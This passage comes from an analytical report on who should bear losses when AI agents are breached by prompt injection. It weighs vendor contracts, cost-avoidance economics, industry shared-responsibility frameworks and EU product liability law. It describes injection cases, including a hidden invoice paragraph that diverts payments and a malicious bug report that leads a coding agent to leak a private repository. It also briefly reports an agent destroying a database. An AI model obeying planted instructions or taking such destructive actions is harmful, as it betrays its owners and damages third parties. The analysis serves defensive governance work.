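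The usual answer, that customers can choose a supplier with better terms, doesn't help much while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all make the customer responsible for the agent. But competition has changed these contracts before, when vendors took on a risk that worried their customers. Mondaq's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that by the start of 2024, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and several others had promised to protect paying customers from intellectual property claims over AI output.

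Supporters can explain why vendors that cover copyright claims haven't offered to cover breaches. A vendor chooses its own training data, so it can estimate the risk of a copyright claim, but it doesn't choose which ledger its model can edit. Yet OpenAI already limits its exposure to risks that depend partly on the customer, because its intellectual property protection lapses if the customer has disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. A vendor could offer to cover breaches on a similar condition, such as the customer keeping a policy engine switched on and giving the agent only the permissions on an agreed list. The need to control the risk is therefore a reason to attach conditions to the vendor's promise, but doesn't by itself justify refusing to make one.

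Unsafe defaults are the hardest objection to answer, because they undermine the claim that the deployer chose the risk. Rijo (2026), in *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits*, notes that earlier wording made advertisers responsible when they chose to use Meta's AI tools, while the new clause also covers features that Meta switches on itself. Advertising agencies complain that the tools have added translations and images to live campaigns without anyone asking. Advertisers have to keep switching the tools off in each campaign or accept the risk. No attacker was involved, and most of these tools are simpler than agents, but a supplier could use the same wording for an agent that arrives with its sandbox off or a tool that treats all incoming text as trusted.

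A deployer that knows about a default and can change it makes a choice by leaving it alone. This applies to many defaults, including OpenClaw's sandbox. It doesn't apply to a setting that the supplier hid or one that the deployer can't change, like the broad powers of Railway's tokens. The argument from control doesn't justify holding the deployer responsible for those settings, but the contracts mostly hold it responsible anyway.

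National Law Review advises businesses to plan on the assumption that courts will enforce these terms, although European or American law may override some of them. In *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026), Mayer Brown expects disputes over whether the agent's developer should have anticipated and blocked a malicious prompt injection. More generally, it expects disputes over harm to outsiders to depend on the contract, the safeguards that were or should have been in place, how far the customer modified the agent, and what the customer told it to do. A firm that had kept the supplier's safeguards on and saved its logs could at least show that it had used the control it had. This would be much harder for a firm that had given a general-purpose agent its bank login and told it to handle the post.

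## The case that model vendors and agent developers should answer

The case for holding suppliers responsible starts with the faults that only they can fix. The firm with the accounts assistant can lose money through such a fault even if it limits what every login can access and keeps every safeguard on.

Only the model vendor can change how the model treats untrusted text, and one change protects every customer. The agent developer alone decides how the harness combines a stranger's email with the user's request, what the tools can do, and which protections are on by default. Both also know that agents are vulnerable to prompt injection. OpenAI sells agents that read strangers' email even though it concedes that prompt injection may never go away completely.

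A deployer that bears the losses from a breach can't estimate them well before buying an assistant, because the vendor has the test results and hears about attacks on other customers. The deployer may therefore buy an assistant that costs more in fees and losses than it saves, and a vendor with a safer model may be unable to charge extra for it.

Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways to keep a human agent in line, which are incentives, monitoring and enforcement, might not work on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. This is a reason to doubt the comparison that people who favour deployer responsibility draw between an AI agent and a clerk, whose mind an employer can't inspect either. A clerk who fears for her job will think twice about a strange request, but a firm can't threaten a model with dismissal. The firm can still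 limit the agent's access, but the agent's judgement comes largely from training that the vendor controls.

Toyo Keizai's *深刻さを増すハッキング* reports that Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, the White House adviser David Sacks and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, have all come to support legal liability for AI companies. They had in mind AI systems that run out of control. Their support doesn't necessarily extend to cases where an outsider steers an agent, because then there is an attacker to blame and often a deployer who gave the agent too much access.

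### The vendor's faults and the developer's

For an agent like the accounts assistant, the case against the agent developer is stronger than the case against the model vendor. The developer knows the assistant will handle payments, so it can build in a rule that account numbers must match the ledger, which works even when the model fails. The vendor sells the same model for thousands of purposes and can only make failures rarer.

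In this sense, the agent developers were responsible for the failures of Cursor and of the bug-repair agent that IBM tested. A better harness would have prevented the harm whatever the model did, though a better model might also have avoided it.

A vendor is easiest to blame when it knew something its customers couldn't. It might, without telling anyone, replace a model with one that is easier to fool, leave a known attack unaddressed for months, or advertise a test result that doesn't hold in ordinary use. A vendor is much harder to blame if it has done everything current methods allow and one attack in a thousand still succeeds.

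When one company supplies both the model and the agent, as OpenAI does with Atlas, it controls the training and the defaults and has no other supplier to blame.

### The least-cost avoider

Zabierek and Lord want responsibility to rest with those best positioned to prevent harm. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave an economic argument for assigning responsibility this way in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way to do this is to place the loss on the least-cost avoider, the party that can avoid it most cheaply. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents, so courts and officials don't have to work out in advance which precautions are worthwhile.

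Two years later, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff changed the test slightly, asking which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. This test is awkward to apply to agents because the relevant knowledge is divided between the vendor, which knows how often injections succeed against its model, and the deployer, which knows how much money the agent can move.

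It matters who the law holds liable for losses because small firms can't negotiate with a large vendor, and buyers struggle to tell which model is safer when vendors' tests of the same model give conflicting results. If bargaining were free and everyone were well informed, it would matter less who was liable, because a firm that bore the losses could pay the vendor to make the model safer.

Supporters of liability for ordinary software have long argued similarly that the maker of a widely used program can remove a flaw once, whereas ten thousand customers would each have to guard against it. The White House took this position in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, which proposed legislation to stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and to protect companies that develop their software securely. The usual counterargument is that customers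 can sometimes prevent the harm more cheaply, for instance by installing a patch the maker has already issued.

Neither the model vendor nor the agent developer can remove prompt injection from an agent the way a programmer removes a known bug. But under the theory, a precaution only has to be worth its cost, and one that reduces the risk without eliminating it can meet that test.

### A better model and a payee check

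Suppose that each firm using the accounts assistant can expect to lose $10,000 a year to diverted payments. The firm could spend $2,000 a year on a payee check, which compares every account number with an independent record and would prevent 90% of the loss. The vendor could spend $100 per firm on improving its model, which would prevent 40%. These figures are invented, and they assume the two measures work independently, so the better model would also prevent 40% of the loss that the check misses.

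| Measures taken | Cost of measures | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Better model only | $100 | $6,000 | $6,100 |
| Payee check only | $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Both | $2,100 | $600 | $2,700 |

Doing both is cheapest. Even after the firm has installed the check, the better model saves another $400 for $100.

If the firm bears every loss, it will install the check, but the vendor has no direct reason to improve the model. The total is then $3,000 per firm, $300 more than necessary. For a vendor with 10,000 such customers, that wastes $3 million a year. If the vendor bears every loss, it will improve the model, but the firm has no reason to pay for the check, and the total is $6,100.

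A rule that had to pick one party should pick the deployer here, because the deployer's payee check prevents far more of the loss than the vendor's better model does. The better model on its own saves more per dollar spent, $40 compared with $4.50 for the check. The phrase "least-cost avoider" can mislead by suggesting that there is only one.

The agent developer could change this result by building the payee check into the assistant. Each firm would then only have to connect the check to its records, probably for much less than $2,000. That would make the developer the cheapest provider of the most important measure, which is a good reason to hold it responsible for leaving the check out.

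The number of customers also matters, because training costs about the same however many firms use the model. Suppose the improvement costs $1 million in total. At a saving of $400 for each firm that already has the check, it pays for itself once there are more than 2,500 such firms.

The assumption of independence may also be wrong. If the better model stopped only attacks that the check already stops, it would add nothing for a firm with the check. For that firm, the improvement is worth $100 only if it removes at least a tenth of the remaining $1,000.

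### What 272 experts thought

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 people from 37 countries with experience of AI risk who should deal with 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. Of the participants, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, scoring seven kinds of party from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

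For nearly every risk, the median score for developers of general-purpose models was 4 or 5. Governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. One of the 24 risks, security vulnerabilities in AI systems, covers breached agents as well as flaws in hardware and programming tools, and 103 participants claimed expertise in it. A participant who disagreed with the majority said "the consensus view" on this risk was that model developers are primarily responsible.

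This participant argued that the vulnerability is in the system, not the model, and that "no system is expected to secure itself". The participant said that whoever deploys the model should manage its weaknesses, including unknown ones, and that a model developer should answer only when it also deploys the model, for instance as a service. Another comment located the flaw in the model, because the model processes every prompt the same way, whoever wrote it. But it also said that only outside safeguards can reduce the danger, and that they will sometimes fail.

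The dissent is right that a model can't enforce a firm's payment rules, but that doesn't clearly make the firm responsible. The study's definition of "deployer" includes companies that put AI into products for their customers, and a "user" is anyone who relies on an AI system without changing it much. The company that built the accounts assistant could therefore be the deployer, and the firm that bought it only a user. On that reading, the dissent supports holding the agent developer responsible.

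The scores also don't show who should pay compensation. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, the study defined responsibility as having three components: an obligation to lead, the capability to act, and influence over whether the harm happens. Participants gave one score for all three, and nobody asked them about compensation. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't settle how best to hold each party accountable.

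They argue that voluntary action by developers isn't enough, since a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. They also warn that when many parties share responsibility, none of them may end up taking it. Their third argument, that deployers act too late or on too small a scale, concerns the most severe harms, such as AI-assisted weapons. It doesn't apply to the invoice fraud, where checking the payee just before the money leaves is late but still works.

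The panel's make-up may have affected the result. More than a hundred participants worked at universities, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. A large bank is likely to be a deployer and would benefit if vendors took on more of the risk, though Saeri and colleagues state that the bank didn't influence data collection or analysis.

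### The exchange at Reuters NEXT

Business leaders had a similar argument at the Reuters NEXT conference in New York in December 2026. *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (Reuters, 2026) reports that AI-assisted hackers had compromised more than 100 companies' websites that autumn.

Steve Cahillane, chief executive of the food company Kraft Heinz, wanted "a much heavier dose of responsibility" from those who create the models, though he wasn't sure who should pay for the attacks. In CNA's *Scary pace of AI needs more intelligent oversight, less self-policing*, he also complained that the people making a fortune from AI are often the ones who say it may wipe out civilisation. Carol Tomé, who runs the delivery company UPS, put more weight on her own company's duties. She said she would feel "very responsible" if something happened to the 70 petabytes of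 data UPS holds. Asked whether AI companies should help with the costs, she said that accountability and responsibility should be aligned, but that any solution had to be "situation-specific".

Amin Vahdat, Google's head of infrastructure, called it a good question and compared it to asking whether computer makers should be liable when people use their machines to do harm. One Delphi participant, commenting on discriminatory AI, similarly argued that if the law blamed knife makers more than the people who use knives in crimes, the makers would eventually sell only blunt knives.

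All of these comments are about people misusing a tool, specifically criminals who use models to attack others. The criminal is then the vendor's customer, and the victim may never have dealt with the vendor. When an outsider breaches an agent, the customer is usually the victim, and the product has obeyed a stranger instead of its owner. Few people would blame a laptop maker because a burglar planned a break-in on its laptop, but they might well blame it if the laptop took orders from anyone who emailed the owner. On the other hand, a customer who chose the agent and gave it access to the ledger had a chance to prevent the loss, and someone attacked by a hacker using a model may not have had one.

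### Whether a vendor could afford it

A vendor's customers share the same few models, so one malicious instruction could work against thousands of them in a week. Insurers worry about this kind of event. Rzeczpospolita's *„Ryzyko systemowe”* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude damage caused by AI from companies' policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could cope with a $400 million loss at one company, but not with 10,000 losses at once.

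In the invented example, the remaining losses average $600 a year at each of 10,000 firms, or $6 million a year in total. But the vendor might pay nothing for nine years and $60 million in the tenth. The vendor also has little control over the size of each loss.

Many losses could occur at once no matter who has to pay for them. Leaving them with 10,000 deployers may make them easier to survive, but it also gives the one company that could fix the common fault less reason to do so. A legislature could cap vendors' liability well above the limit of 12 months' fees in many contracts, and require vendors to insure up to that cap. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did both for nuclear power in the United States. This approach would work only if insurers were willing to sell the cover, and the requests for exclusions suggest that some aren't. But those exclusions would leave deployers uninsured as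 well, so exempting vendors from liability doesn't solve the problem.

### Open-weight models and small developers

A company that publishes an open-weight model lets anyone download, run and change it. The company may earn nothing from a particular user, and it can't withdraw downloaded copies or stop anyone from training away the model's resistance to prompt injection. If it were liable for every agent built on the model, it would probably stop publishing open-weight models.

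The theory of the least-cost avoider doesn't require holding the developer of an open-weight model liable. An agent developer who chooses such a model can test it, put controls around it and replace it, and so can be held responsible for the finished agent. The 2023 US National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed similar treatment for ordinary software, sparing open-source developers whose components end up in someone else's commercial product. Agent developers would then have to account for the lack of a liable vendor when comparing prices. Without such a rule, liability for vendors of paid models could push customers towards free models for which nobody is responsible.

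Liability could leave the market to a few large companies, because they can spread the cost of lawyers, testing and insurance over many customers, while an agent developer with fifty customers may be unable to pay for a single lawsuit. But a stolen payment costs the victim just as much when the developer is small, and some of the best precautions are cheap, such as leaving the sandbox on by default or limiting the agent to a list of allowed commands. It seems fair to expect these precautions of any developer who sells an agent that can move money, and to expect expensive testing only of companies with enough customers to justify it.

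### Whether deployers would stop taking care

If the vendor repaid every diverted payment, the firm in the example would save $2,000 by dropping its payee check, but the expected loss would rise from $600 to $6,000. The vendor would raise its prices to cover the higher loss, so careful customers would pay for careless ones. A firm would still have some reason to avoid fraud, which annoys its suppliers and takes up its staff's time, but perhaps not enough to justify the check.

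Sharing the losses can solve this. Suppose the firm bears a share *s* of each loss and the vendor bears the rest. Once the vendor has improved the model, adding the check saves the firm $5,400*s*, which exceeds the check's $2,000 cost if *s* is above 37%. Once the firm has added the check, improving the model saves the vendor $400(1 − *s*), which exceeds the $100 cost of the improvement if *s* is below 75%. Both companies therefore have a reason to act if the firm bears between 37% and 75% of each loss.

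But a fixed split doesn't always work. If the check cost $4,500, it would still be worth installing, because it saves $5,400. The firm would install it only if it bore more than 83% of the loss, and the vendor's share would then be too small to make it act. A rule based on fault avoids this by charging each company for the extra loss caused by leaving out its own worthwhile measure, which is $5,400 for the firm and $400 for the vendor. Both would then act at either price, but someone would have to decide which measures each company should have taken.

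## Dividing responsibility by control, between companies and within them

A court that divides a loss by fault has to decide afterwards which precautions each company should have taken. Companies can settle this in advance by listing the parts of a system and naming who is responsible for each one. Cloud computing has worked this way for years, and several industry groups now want to do the same for agents.

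### The model from cloud computing

A firm that runs software on its own computers has to secure all of it. When firms began renting computers from companies like Amazon, it was unclear whether the provider or the customer was liable for a breach. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) reports that both turned out to be liable. The provider secures the hardware and the software that divides each machine among customers. The customer secures what it puts there, including its data, logins and settings.

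How a cloud provider and its customer divide responsibility depends on the service. According to AWS's *Shared responsibility*, a customer who rents a virtual server has to patch its operating system and configure its firewall. With a storage service, AWS runs the operating system, and the customer manages its data and decides who can open it.

Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* extends the idea to AI with three layers: the platform, which includes the model and its built-in safety controls; the application that connects to the platform; and how people use the application. The application layer covers any application that a customer builds or deploys, along with its data sources and connectors. This is too broad for the accounts assistant because it groups the software company that wrote the harness with the firm that connected it to the ledger.

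The cloud model is harder to apply to agents because one action can depend on four organisations. When the accounts assistant changes Harlow Paper's bank details, the vendor's model selects the action, the developer's harness passes it on, the ledger company's software carries it out, and the firm's login authorises it. No one is as obviously at fault for that change, or for the attacks on the GitHub agents, as a customer is for leaving a rented server unpatched.

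*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack of this kind a compound threat. In one of its examples, a stranger posted a malicious bug report in a public GitHub repository. A coding agent read it, opened a private repository and published the contents. The agent had permission for each step, but the combination was dangerous. A list that assigns responsibility for each part separately may leave nobody to check how the parts combine.

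### What the industry's schemes leave unassigned

The Frontier Model Forum lists five kinds of party. Model developers should keep working on defences against prompt injection and help the companies downstream add safeguards. Deployers should isolate their agents, limit access and watch for odd behaviour. Users decide which agents to use and how much to trust them. Third parties, such as merchants, may also be able to help.

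The Forum defines the fifth kind, "tooling and harness providers", but gives them no duties. This is a serious gap, because the software company that sells the accounts assistant is probably a harness provider by the Forum's definition. Nobody on the list has a clear duty to keep the text of an invoice separate from the assistant's instructions, and the service that scans the invoices has no stated duty either. The Forum says guidance should match the layers each party controls, but it has not yet written any for the companies that control the harness and the tools.

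The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group in which Anthropic, IBM and Cisco take part, recommends that the parties agree on accountability "before any model selection or system development begins", partly because the agreement affects where the controls go (CoSAI, 2025). If the firm expects the developer to check account numbers and the developer expects the firm to do it, they should find out before the first invoice arrives.

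This advice works best for a firm that builds its own agent. When a firm buys a finished assistant, the developer has already chosen the model and may later replace it. The buyer could still ask for a written division of duties and for notice whenever the model changes.

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) turns the principle into a scheme with five layers and eight kinds of party. Its main rule is that there should be "exactly one accountable party per component". It applies the rule to a chatbot that exposes personal data after a prompt injection:

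- The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting its known weaknesses.
- The cloud provider is accountable for the isolation that limits how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer is accountable for the guardrails and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deployer is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access and responding to the incident.

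The last two overlap, because both the developer and the deployer have to limit which data the chatbot can reach. CoSAI's tables also depart from the rule. They mark many of the customer's duties as "Shared", and the developer and the supplier of the agent platform have "shared accountability" for the most autonomous agents.

CoSAI also shifts accountability as an agent becomes more autonomous. If a person starts every action, the organisation using the agent is accountable for what the agent does. If a person only supervises the agent or approves its plans, accountability moves to the application developer. The accounts assistant doesn't fit a single level, because a clerk releases every payment but nobody approves changes to the ledger. The firm would have to classify each kind of action separately.

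CoSAI deliberately sets no consequences for a party that fails in its duty. It leaves liability and compensation to the law and contracts, and advises companies to cover them in their agreements. In the invoice fraud, CoSAI's framework could show whose control was missing, but not who should repay the money.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) adds an "Agent Owner" to an existing scheme that divides 247 control objectives among five roles. The owner has "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions", so somebody is accountable for everything the other roles leave out. In most cases the owner would presumably be the deployer, so the result could be close to what the vendors' contracts already say.

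### Engineers or the security team

Inside the deployer, people disagree over whether an agent's security belongs to the engineers who build or configure it or to the security team.

The engineers choose the agent's tools and logins, so they make most of the decisions that determine what an attacker could do with it. They also know which permissions the agent needs. A security team that reviews the accounts assistant a week before launch will see that its login can edit the ledger, but may not know that the assistant only has to read it. If the security team were responsible for the agent's security, the engineers could leave the login as it was until somebody objected. The engineers usually make the repairs too, since they know how to change a tool or a payment rule without breaking the assistant.

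One argument for making the security team responsible is that, when something goes wrong, somebody may have to revoke the assistant's credentials at two in the morning, even though this stops invoice processing until the assistant is back. The engineers who built it may be asleep, or reluctant to shut down their own project because of one odd log entry. The security team is also more likely to notice that the same stranger has written to three of the firm's agents. Engineers also have a conflict of interest, because their managers mostly judge them on whether the agent works and is delivered on time.

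CoSAI gives a sample plan for who can stop an agent. Software handles minor problems, and operations staff can redirect or pause the agent. After a safety violation, an incident commander halts it within ten seconds, and the chief information security officer (CISO) or another executive can order an emergency shutdown. Ten seconds is very fast for a person, but it would have been too slow for PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds. Software, such as a circuit breaker, therefore has to be able to stop an agent in some cases without waiting for a person. Engineers have to build it, and the security team should probably set the thresholds.

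A sensible split makes the engineers responsible for the agent's design, permissions and repairs. The security team sets minimum requirements, monitors the agent and can stop it without asking the engineers first. For the most autonomous agents, CoSAI wants companies to test the stop mechanism monthly or after each new deployment. For agents that people supervise more closely, it wants quarterly tests. The head of accounts also needs a role, because neither engineers nor security staff can decide how large a payment the firm is willing to lose.

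Many firms can't divide the work this way. A small firm that buys the accounts assistant may have no engineers or security team, only a clerk who followed the installation guide. The agent developer then makes most of the decisions that the firm's engineers would otherwise make, which strengthens the case for holding the developer responsible for the defaults.

### Who holds these duties now

In Splunk's *CISO Report 2026*, 96% of CISOs said they were responsible for AI governance, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Help Net Security's *The CISO role keeps getting heavier* adds that 78% worry about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier.

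Splunk sells security monitoring software, so it benefits when CISOs feel exposed. Oxford Economics' *The CISO Report 2026* (2026) reports a sample of 650 CISOs, surveyed in July and August 2025. The worry was about security incidents in general, not breached agents, and it doesn't show how often CISOs are sued. The 96% figure comes from CISOs describing their own jobs, and engineers at the same companies might have claimed some of the same duties.

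Employees seem less sure who is in charge. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that Asana surveyed 2,025 office workers in Britain and the United States in 2025, and a third didn't know whom to contact about a problem with AI. Asana sells software for organising work, so it has a commercial interest in the finding too. But ITPro also cites a Wharton report, which found that a third of enterprises have no individual role accountable for AI. These results can be consistent with Splunk's, because a CISO may have AI governance as one of many duties without other employees knowing it. None of the figures separates engineers from security teams, so they don't show which group looks after agents in practice.

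An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine advises worried CISOs to record, before an incident, who may approve an agent and how much autonomy it gets, and to rehearse what happens when it does something unauthorised. If participants need more than a minute to say who owns the response, the firm has found its first gap. This is good advice, but the piece also claims that documented governance protects a CISO better than security tools do. That may be true in court, but a signed approval form won't stop an agent from paying a stranger. The legal protection is also untested, since the piece itself says that no major case on executives' liability for an agent has been decided.

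Personal liability could also do harm if it doesn't come with authority. A CISO who might be held liable for an agent that other people configured and that the CISO can't stop has good reason to oppose every agent. Employees might then connect agents without asking.

### Why the cause is hard to establish afterwards

Dividing responsibility depends on finding out which control failed. The accountability chapter of the guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explains why this is difficult. In its example, several agents work together to approve payments or update records, and the outcome is wrong. One agent plans the task, another retrieves information and a third acts on it. Each agent keeps its own log, and no log contains the whole decision.

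An agent may also start other agents without its operators' knowledge. Its tools may run outside the systems the firm monitors. The logs can be enormous and repetitive, which makes the important line hard to find, and the agent may have finished long before anyone looks.

Investigators of ordinary software often recreate the conditions of a failure to see whether it happens again. The agencies warn that an agent can act differently even when the prompt appears identical, because models choose their output partly at random and because other text in the input may have changed. If the model obeys the stranger's hidden paragraph 2% of the time, an investigator who replayed the invoice 20 times would have a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need 149 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If the vendor has since replaced the model, the replay may be useless.

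The firm therefore needs records from the time of the attack, and several companies may hold them:

| Record | What it would settle in the invoice fraud | Who would probably hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the vendor had changed the model since the firm last tested the assistant | Model vendor and agent developer |
| Prompts, including notes from memory | Whether the hidden paragraph reached the model | Whoever runs the harness |
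| Data sources | Which email or note supplied the new account number | Whoever runs the harness |
| Tool calls and their results | What the assistant asked the ledger to change | Whoever runs the harness, and the ledger company or the firm |
| Permissions at the time | Whether the assistant could edit the ledger, and who had allowed it | The firm |
| Approvals | What the clerk saw before releasing the payment | The firm |

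The industry groups' published lists are incomplete. CoSAI wants agents to record their identity, their tool calls, their messages to other agents, any human override and any attempt to cross a boundary. It also wants their written reasoning where available, though that may not reveal the real cause of an action. Its list omits the model version and the permissions in force at the time, which are needed to tell whether the vendor or the firm had changed something. The Frontier Model Forum describes auditable records of an agent's inputs, rationale and approvals only as "a possible future state".

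Jha and colleagues point out that common audit standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, generally assume that people write, review and approve changes to software. If a coding agent writes, reviews and approves a change alone, there is no human approval to record, and it is unclear who is responsible for a flaw in the change.

Even with good records, investigators can find more than one cause for a breach. The agencies recommend a method called CAST, in which investigators examine how the whole system works together instead of searching for one broken part. The findings should help everyone make repairs, but they may be less useful to a judge deciding which of four companies should pay.

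### Who can install, notice and repair each control

The next table divides the work for the accounts assistant, assuming the firm bought the assistant from a software company that rents its model from a vendor.

| Control | Who can install it | Who can see it fail | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against injections | Model vendor | Vendor, in tests; agent developer, if it can read the prompts | Model vendor |
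| Separation of invoice text from instructions | Agent developer | Agent developer | Agent developer |
| Read-only ledger login | The firm's engineers, if the ledger and the assistant support it | Security team, from the ledger's log | The firm's engineers |
| Match between account number and ledger | Agent developer, in the assistant; or the firm, in its payment system | Accounts department, often when a supplier complains | Whoever installed it |
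| Short-lived mail token | The firm, if the developer and mail provider support it | Mail provider and security team | Security team revokes the token; developer fixes its storage |
| Accurate scanning of invoices | Scanning service | Scanning service, or a clerk who checks the original | Scanning service |
| Approval of payments | The firm, if the assistant only drafts them | Accounts department, if it tests the clerk with forgeries | Head of accounts |
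| Emergency stop | Agent developer builds it; security team operates it | Security team, in a drill | Agent developer |

The account-number match is probably the most valuable control against this fraud, and it is the only one that either party could install. Each may assume that the other has done it, so the contract should make one of them responsible, even if the other adds a second check.

The party that first notices a failure often can't repair it. The accounts department learns about the fraud when Harlow Paper asks for its money, but the department can't change the harness or retrain the model. Unless the firm reports the attack to the developer, and the developer passes the report on to the vendor, the same paragraph will keep working on other customers. None of the columns covers this duty to report, so the contract needs to cover it as well.

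*Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI* (Srinivasan and Rao, 2026) describes an attack through an agent integration, apparently the theft of Drift's tokens, that went on for ten days without setting off an alert. Salesforce's logs had recorded the attack, but logs help only if someone is responsible for reading them.

### Whether sharing responsibility lets everyone off

Critics of shared responsibility object that it gives every party somebody else to blame. CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong* (2026) describes this problem. The model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the limits of the model. CoSAI expects its framework to end this blame-shifting.

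The incidents support part of the objection. The makers of the two products that IBM tested relied on customers to understand the risk or add safeguards, and PocketOS and Railway could each name something the other should have done. In these cases, at least two parties could have provided the missing protection. Responsibility was clearer for EchoLeak, because Microsoft ran all the failed barriers and repaired them itself. Only Salesloft, Salesforce and Google could revoke Drift's tokens for everyone, and they did. Sharing responsibility therefore seems to do the most harm when two parties could install the same control and nobody has said which of them should.

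Naming one party for each control, as CoSAI recommends, would help with that. But it wouldn't end every dispute, because a well-defended agent has several controls that could each stop the same attack. If the stranger gets his money, the training, the separation of text, the account check and the clerk's approval have all failed or were never there. The vendor can rightly say that the developer's check should have caught the payment, and the developer can rightly say the same about the clerk. The scheme identifies what each of them should repair, but it doesn't settle who bears the loss.

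Responsibilities would be harder to evade if the contract set consequences for failing to meet them. The contract could require the developer to pay a fixed share of any loss that a check it omitted would have prevented, whatever the clerk did afterwards. It could also state that a party without records is presumed to have failed in its duty, which would discourage companies from discarding logs that might count against them. A large bank might get a developer to agree to such terms, but a firm with ten employees probably couldn't.

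Some breaches will happen even though the vendor trained its model well and the developer and the firm installed every control on the list, because an attacker used a method nobody had anticipated. Assigning responsibility by control doesn't determine who is responsible for these breaches unless the scheme names a default owner, as the Cloud Security Alliance does. Under most current contracts, the deployer bears the loss unless the law requires otherwise.

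## What European Union law says about a breached agent

European Union law overrides contracts that leave every loss with the deployer, but mainly when the victim is a private person. The rules are spread over four laws, on defective products, cybersecurity, AI and personal data. The cybersecurity and AI laws regulate suppliers but do not give victims a right to compensation.

### Who counts as the maker of an agent

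The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products even if they took every precaution. It covers software whether the customer installs it or uses it as an online service. A company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

Suppose a woman installs an assistant on her home computer, and a hidden instruction on a web page makes it delete twenty years of family photographs. She pays a specialist €3,000 to recover them. She can claim the money from the agent developer if she proves that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The developer can't use a disclaimer or liability cap against her, because no contract can limit this liability towards the injured person.

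She can probably claim from the model vendor too. The directive also applies to makers of components, including intangible ones, if the component made the finished product defective. Although the directive doesn't cover services as such, its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, treat software supplied as a service as a product. A vendor that rents out its model over the internet may therefore still be liable. A digital service can also be a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, and an assistant can't work without its model. No court has tested this reading yet.

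The vendor has a better defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product. It could argue that the developer should never have let the assistant delete files without asking. If both companies are liable, the woman can demand the full €3,000 from either, and whoever pays can try to recover a share from the other under national law. The directive bars liability caps only against the injured person, so the vendor's cap may still apply to the developer's claim, and a developer that pays in full could recover very little.

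Most of the big vendors are American. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

### When a vulnerable agent is defective

Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. When deciding whether a product is defective, courts must consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. According to the recitals, a security vulnerability alone can make a product defective.

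Every language model is vulnerable to prompt injection to some degree, so courts will have to decide how much vulnerability makes a product defective. A supplier can argue that the public has no right to expect a level of safety that nobody can provide, and that the arrival of a better product doesn't by itself make an older one defective. The victim can reply that the agent as a whole could have been safe even though its model wasn't, for instance if it had asked before deleting anything. That reply is convincing when an obvious control was missing, but weaker when a well-defended agent failed once in thousands of attacks.

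Under the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a note like the one Anthropic added to its code-review tool would not be a complete defence.

Suppliers can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This will be hard to prove for prompt injection, which researchers have discussed publicly since 2022, even if the attacker's exact wording was new. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Finland's draft law doesn't allow this defence.

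Under the directive, the maker of a defective product also can't reduce its liability by blaming somebody else who exploited the defect. The recitals give the example of an attacker who exploits a security vulnerability. A court may reduce the compensation if the victim was careless, perhaps by ignoring a security update.

The maker remains responsible for as long as it can update the product. It is liable for defects that an update introduces and for defects that remain because it failed to supply a necessary security update. A maker that replaced its agent's model with one that is easier to manipulate couldn't defend itself by arguing that the original was safe.

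### Getting at the evidence

The woman probably can't prove much on her own, because the companies may hold the prompts and the records of tool calls. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it has to compile for the purpose. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

Germany has gone further by letting courts also order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and software providers, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). This would help if she sued only the developer and the vendor held the important records. But third parties can withhold trade secrets, and their refusal doesn't create a presumption against the defendant.

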